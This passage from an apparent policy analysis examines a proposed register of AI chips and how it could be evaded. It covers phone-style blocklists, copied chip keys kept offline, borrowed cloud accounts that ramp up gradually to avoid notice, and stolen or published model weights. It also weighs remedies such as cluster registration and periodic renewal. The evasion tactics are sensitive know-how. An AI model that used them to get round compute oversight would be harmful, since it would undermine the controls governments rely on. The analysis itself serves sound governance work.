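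Thieves can also send phones to places where the blocklist doesn't apply. London's Metropolitan Police said in October 2025 that it had broken up a gang suspected of smuggling up to 40,000 stolen phones to China in a year. A British operator can block a phone on its own network, but not on the network of a foreign operator that doesn't use the shared list.

Chips with built-in keys avoid much of the first problem, because copying a label doesn't copy the key. If someone extracts a key and uses it on a second device, the register may receive replies from two places at once. The staff would know one was a copy, though they might need an inspector to tell which. A smuggler could prevent the duplicate replies by keeping the original chip offline, so their absence doesn't prove that every key is safe.

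Blocklists are less effective against stolen chips than stolen phones. A phone is of little use if no network will connect it, and networks can check the blocklist every time the thief switches it on. A stolen GPU can run in a private data centre for years without connecting to an outside network. Blocklisting it would make it harder to resell or repair through honest companies, but wouldn't stop someone from using it to train a model.

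### Borrowed accounts

A customer that has passed every check can lend its account to one that would fail. This is easier than building a shell company, because the documents are real and the verified firm has an ordinary business. It could also make the firm a large profit for almost no work. Renting 700 H100s at Nebius's October 2026 price would cost about $2.3 million a month, and passing them on at a 10% markup would yield a profit of about $227,000 a month.

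A provider can make lending harder by tying each login to a physical security key, but the customer can hand over the key too, or run the borrower's jobs itself. Watching for changes in use is more useful. If an architecture firm that rendered buildings during office hours starts using all its chips day and night, the provider has a reason to ask what changed. But there may be a good explanation, and a patient borrower can increase its use gradually to avoid notice.

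Lending one account doesn't let anyone escape a limit on total compute, since the provider still counts the hours. The limit fails when one borrower uses accounts at several firms, because each account looks like a separate customer, even if bookings are compared by name. To connect the accounts, investigators would have to find shared payments, staff or network addresses, or get a tip from an insider. A licence or rental contract could at least make the lender liable for everything the borrower does, which would make $227,000 a month less attractive to the lender.

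### Models that leave the data centre

A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and a copy works as well as the original. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which take up 405 gigabytes at one byte each. Someone with access to the file could send it over a connection of one gigabit per second in under an hour, or carry it out on a portable drive. The chip register would not reveal the copying, because no chips would have moved.

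Running the model takes far less hardware than training it. Meta used 16,384 H100s for at least 54 days of the training run. A copy stored at one byte per weight fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s, about 1/2,000 as many chips.

The difference comes from the amount of text involved. Training takes about six operations per weight for each of the trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. Producing one token with the finished model takes about two operations per weight, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP for Llama. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, an eight-H100 server could produce about 1,000 tokens a second. That is enough for one criminal group or laboratory, and the server would be below the draft treaty's registration limit.

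A register is more useful for limiting the use of a model on a large scale. Running a model for its users over its lifetime typically takes an amount of compute within a factor of ten of what training took, according to an estimate in the 2026 paper on distributed training. Someone who stole a leading model and wanted to offer it to millions of people, or run a million copies at once, would still need a very large number of chips. The register could help limit how many copies run, but it could not control who has a copy.

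Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker may need to tamper with only one chip to steal a finished model, but with a large number of chips to break a limit on training. If a developer publishes a model's weights, as Meta did with Llama, nobody needs to steal them. Encryption and chips that run only approved models could help keep a model secret, but neither can recall one that has already spread.

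### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | Where it helps | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | Cheaper chips and better training methods | A lower threshold adds owners, and a higher one leaves more of them out |
| Registering clusters in place of chips | Keeping the list short | Chips in transit, and many small sites working together |
| Built-in keys | Copied labels and replica servers | Older chips, borrowed accounts and copied models |
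| Periodic re-registration | Chips that disappear after installation | Losses since the last renewal |
| Accepting a delay | Training of large models | Models that someone has released or stolen |

Registering clusters would save the most work. A one-gigawatt data centre would be a single entry instead of 256,000, and its owner wouldn't have to report every replacement. This approach suits a treaty that starts with the largest sites. But an investigator couldn't use a list of clusters to trace a GPU found in Shenzhen. For export controls, where the main problem is individual servers going missing, a record of each chip is worth the extra effort.

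Under periodic re-registration, an entry would expire unless the owner renewed it, as car registrations do in many countries. If owners renewed every three months, a chip that vanished at a random moment would go unnoticed for about 45 days on average. With yearly renewal, the average would be six months. Frequent renewal takes almost no effort for chips that can send signed replies. Owners of older chips would have to submit paperwork or let someone inspect the hardware, so the registrar might ask them to renew once a year and check a random sample in between.

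For customers, renewal would mean confirming who owns the company and what it uses the compute for. That would reveal a change of ownership, but a company that was secretly lending its account could give the same answers as before.

Even with all these measures, a register mostly delays secret training. Renting the compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP now costs about $310 million. If each year a dollar buys 1.37 times as much computing and the compute needed for the same performance falls by a factor of three, matching the resulting model would cost about $75 million after one year, $18 million after two, $4.5 million after three and $1.1 million after four. Someone with a budget of $1 million would have to wait a little over four years, with or without a register. A register makes it harder for those with more money to train such a model sooner without anyone knowing.

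That delay could easily be shorter or longer. Nebius has just raised its H100 price, so renting doesn't always get cheaper when chips improve, and progress in training methods may speed up or slow down. The delay is more useful if governments and developers use it to prepare, for example by fixing the software flaws that a new model can find before criminals have a model of their own. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, the delay ends that day for anyone who can afford a single server.
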